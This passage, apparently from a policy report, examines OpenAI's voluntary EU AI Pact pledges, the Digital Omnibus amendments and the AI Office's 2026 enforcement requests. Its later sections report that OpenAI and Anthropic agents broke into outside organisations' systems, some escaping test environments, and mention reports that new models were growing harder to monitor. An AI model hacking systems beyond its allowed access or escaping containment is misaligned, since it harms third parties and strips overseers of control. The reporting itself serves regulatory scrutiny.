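| Apple, TikTok | Not on the list | Not on the list |

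All six model developers in the first row signed both the Pact and the Code. Not signing the Pact was a much weaker predictor of what a company would do about the Code. Meta signed neither, but Anthropic and Mistral signed the Code in full. Apple and TikTok are also on neither list, though their absence is not the same as an announced refusal like Meta's. Of the Code's 21 full signatories, only nine had also signed the Pact.

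It is risky to infer a company's attitude to European regulation from whether it signed the Pact, because ignoring the Pact lost a company only a little publicity. Refusing the Code is stronger evidence of disagreement, since a company that did so had to find another way of satisfying its regulator. Signing the Code is weaker evidence of agreement, because the incentives were strong enough to bring in companies with open reservations, such as Google, and one that had wanted the whole law postponed.

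Although Meta had refused some of the Commission's proposals, it announced in July 2026 that it would sign another voluntary code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presented this as a continuation of Meta's work on labelling since February 2024. In 2023, Breton had already described himself and Zuckerberg as "aligned" on watermarking. According to the European Commission, the labelling code, like the Code for models, has official approval as a way to demonstrate compliance.

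OpenAI also signed the labelling code, as did Anthropic, Mistral, Google and Microsoft, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. OpenAI had announced no pledge to mark AI content under the Pact, and it accepted detailed measures for doing so only once a law backed them.

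## OpenAI and the AI Office from the first reports to enforcement, 2025 and 2026

The Pact's first signatories had to report on their pledges at the end of 2025, a few months after OpenAI joined the Code of Practice. The AI Office could not penalise model providers until August 2026. Within weeks of gaining that power, it was demanding information from AI companies.

### What signatories received and reported

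In return for its pledges, a company was named on a public list and could tell the AI Office what it found difficult about the Act. It could also attend the Office's workshops and webinars, though any member of the Pact's open network could do that without making pledges. By December 2025 the network had 3,265 members, according to the European Commission, and seven webinars had drawn more than 36,000 views.

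On 15 December 2025 the Commission announced the Pact's first-year results. The Pact had more than 230 signatories, and the Commission had received 105 reports from them. The Commission said all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the core commitments. It reported strong progress on AI literacy, with companies starting awareness campaigns, tailored training and guidelines for everyday use of AI. Many had adapted procedures they already used for EU data protection law. Signatories raised problems such as the need for timely standards and guidance and the difficulty of working out how the Act fits with other laws.

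The reports could not fully support the claim about "all" signatories, because fewer than half of the signatories had sent one. The rest were to report twelve months after joining. The Commission may have learned about their progress in some other way, but it did not explain how. "Initiated" could also mean very little, since a company that has held one meeting about a governance strategy has arguably initiated a process. By then, the law had already required measures on AI literacy for ten months.

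Companies' reports about themselves can show which measures companies tend to choose and which parts of the law confuse them. Such reports are much weaker evidence that a company kept its promises. The Commission described no checks on the reports, and nobody can tell from a company's own description whether its map of high-risk systems left anything out. The reports also cannot show what the companies would have done without the Pact.

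The Commission did not name the companies that reported, so its account does not show whether OpenAI was among them. It also said that signatories' experiences had contributed to its repository of AI literacy practices, without naming those signatories. The primer in which OpenAI announced its pledges contains no twelve-month report. None of these pages shows which systems OpenAI mapped or how it trains its staff.

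### The Digital Omnibus

According to the European Commission, feedback from the Pact also informed its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law, including the AI Act. The Commission made the proposal in November 2025 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), a month before it announced the signatories' reports, so it probably relied more on what companies had told it earlier in the year.

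It is hard to say how much the feedback mattered. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the changes to late technical standards, slow preparations in the member states and "experience shared by stakeholders". Pact signatories had reported the same problem with standards, but the Commission had also consulted companies outside the Pact, and the legislators did not mention the Pact in their reasons.

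Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, as ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The amendments changed the law behind two of OpenAI's three pledges:

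| Core commitment | Law in September 2024 | Law after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Governance strategy | No specific article | No specific article |
| Mapping of high-risk systems | High-risk rules from August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 for regulated products | The same rules from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | Measures to ensure, to a company's best extent, a "sufficient level" of literacy | Measures to support the development of literacy, with no duty to guarantee any person's level |

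The legislators concluded that a strict AI literacy duty did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones. They kept an obligation on companies but required the Commission and the member states to help them meet it, such as by publishing practical examples.

The delay also extended the mapping pledge, which runs until the high-risk rules apply. But signatories agreed to report only once, so the Pact does not require OpenAI to tell the Commission anything more about its mapping before December 2027.

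Apart from anything it may have said through the Pact, OpenAI publicly called for simpler rules for smaller companies when it announced that it would sign the Code of Practice. It also asked the EU to assess how regulation affected the pace of AI adoption and the supply of energy and training data. The Omnibus extends several concessions for small companies, such as simplified technical documentation, to somewhat larger ones. OpenAI is far too big to use those concessions, though it benefits from the later dates like everyone else. Many others also wanted simpler rules, so the overlap between OpenAI's requests and the Omnibus does not show that OpenAI influenced the result.

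The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's authority over OpenAI in one respect. With some exceptions, the Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, including the power to carry out on-site inspections. The Omnibus also left the Office's powers over the models themselves intact, as Lawfare pointed out while legislators were still negotiating. The Omnibus therefore postponed rules that the Pact had anticipated, but it did not postpone enforcement of the rules on models, which the Pact had not covered.

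### The powers of August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the new powers, which the Commission exercises through the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

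Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with a provider before ordering it to do anything. The provider can volunteer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding, which the Pact's pledges were not. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

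The Office has a fairly small staff for this work. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), it employed 145 people, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. The official said the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for early use of the powers, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

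OpenAI set out its position in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), two days before the powers took effect. It described its Preparedness Framework and a newer Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety and security practices line up with the Code. It also cited its use of outside testers and its system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits. It repeated that rules must be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based".

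OpenAI did not mention the Pact in this statement either, although it named both codes of practice it had signed. It described two kinds of mark for AI-generated content, metadata and watermarks, which it was extending from images to audio. It was still working on marks for text. The law now requires such marks, but the Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add them to systems already on the market.

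The statement is a useful guide to what OpenAI thinks compliance involves. It is limited as evidence of compliance in much the same way as a Pact report, because OpenAI chose what to include. However, the AI Office could now ask for the information OpenAI left out.

### Requests for information

The Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent providers letters titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until the powers took effect. He found the letters less simple than their title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

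Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It had separately put questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

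It is unclear whether OpenAI received a request in August. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received one, but said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Euractiv's questions. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies outside such informal talks, which makes it less likely that OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

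Both companies were certainly in talks with the Commission by then. During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations, in several cases while the companies were testing the agents. Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. OpenAI published its statement on responsible AI the same day and did not mention the incidents in it.

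The Commission confirmed in early September that OpenAI had sent it a formal report on a further incident. In AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission remained "in very close contact with the company". By 11 September he was saying that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen noted that he would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

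In October the Commission moved from talks to formal questions. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. This is the clearest sign of how the relationship had changed, since under the Pact OpenAI could decide for itself what to put in its report.

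Further details of the Commission's requests emerged in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter described in the newsletter, several civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations.

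On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's more cautious answer that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had sent OpenAI formal questions but had not announced an investigation or found that the company broke the law.

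### Whether the Act covers models under test

If the Commission opens investigations, it may first have to establish that the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act binds providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and it exempts research. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. But Bloomberg's sources, according to Stanciuc, said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

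The lawyers' argument is strong for a model that a company has never released. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the exemption would be of little use if it disappeared whenever a test went wrong. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase normally means a planned trial outside the laboratory and does not fit an accidental escape well.

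The argument is weaker if the model was already on sale in Europe at the time of the test, because its provider would then have had a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. An escape during a test would be relevant evidence of how well the company understood and contained a product it was selling. Similar reasoning may apply to a model the company released later, since it should have assessed the risks before release.

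Both companies also signed the Code of Practice, which describes in detail how to assess a model before release. Signing it may make it harder for them to argue that their internal testing is outside the Office's authority, although a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the law.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The AI Office treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike in most visible respects, although OpenAI had signed the Pact and Anthropic had not. It reportedly found both companies' voluntary documents insufficient, sent formal requests to both in October, and was assessing their replies in December.

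The Commission did distinguish between OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026, when it was seeking access to their newest models. Regnier said that OpenAI had been the first to offer access, whereas Anthropic had met officials four or five times without offering it, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Later that month, officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported. Brussels called OpenAI's offer proactive, but the praise was for the offer itself, which came twenty months after the company signed the Pact. The difference between the companies did not last, since by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from both, as Cornelißen reports.

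Cooperation may have brought some benefit in August, when the Commission sent no formal request to some of the companies it was already talking to. If OpenAI was one of them, the benefit came from talks about its models. Anthropic, which never signed the Pact, was having similar talks.

This fits the view that signing the Pact brought OpenAI no visible leniency, but two companies are too few to prove it. Both had signed the Code of Practice, which may have mattered more to the Office than the Pact did. Their records also differed, and if OpenAI's incidents were more serious, equal treatment could have mildly favoured OpenAI. The Office may also have been gentler with one company in private than in public.

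A simpler reason to expect no leniency is that OpenAI could have kept all three of its commitments without answering the AI Office's questions. The Office asked about the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models, and the Pact's footnote had excluded the Act's requirements for general-purpose models from the pledges.
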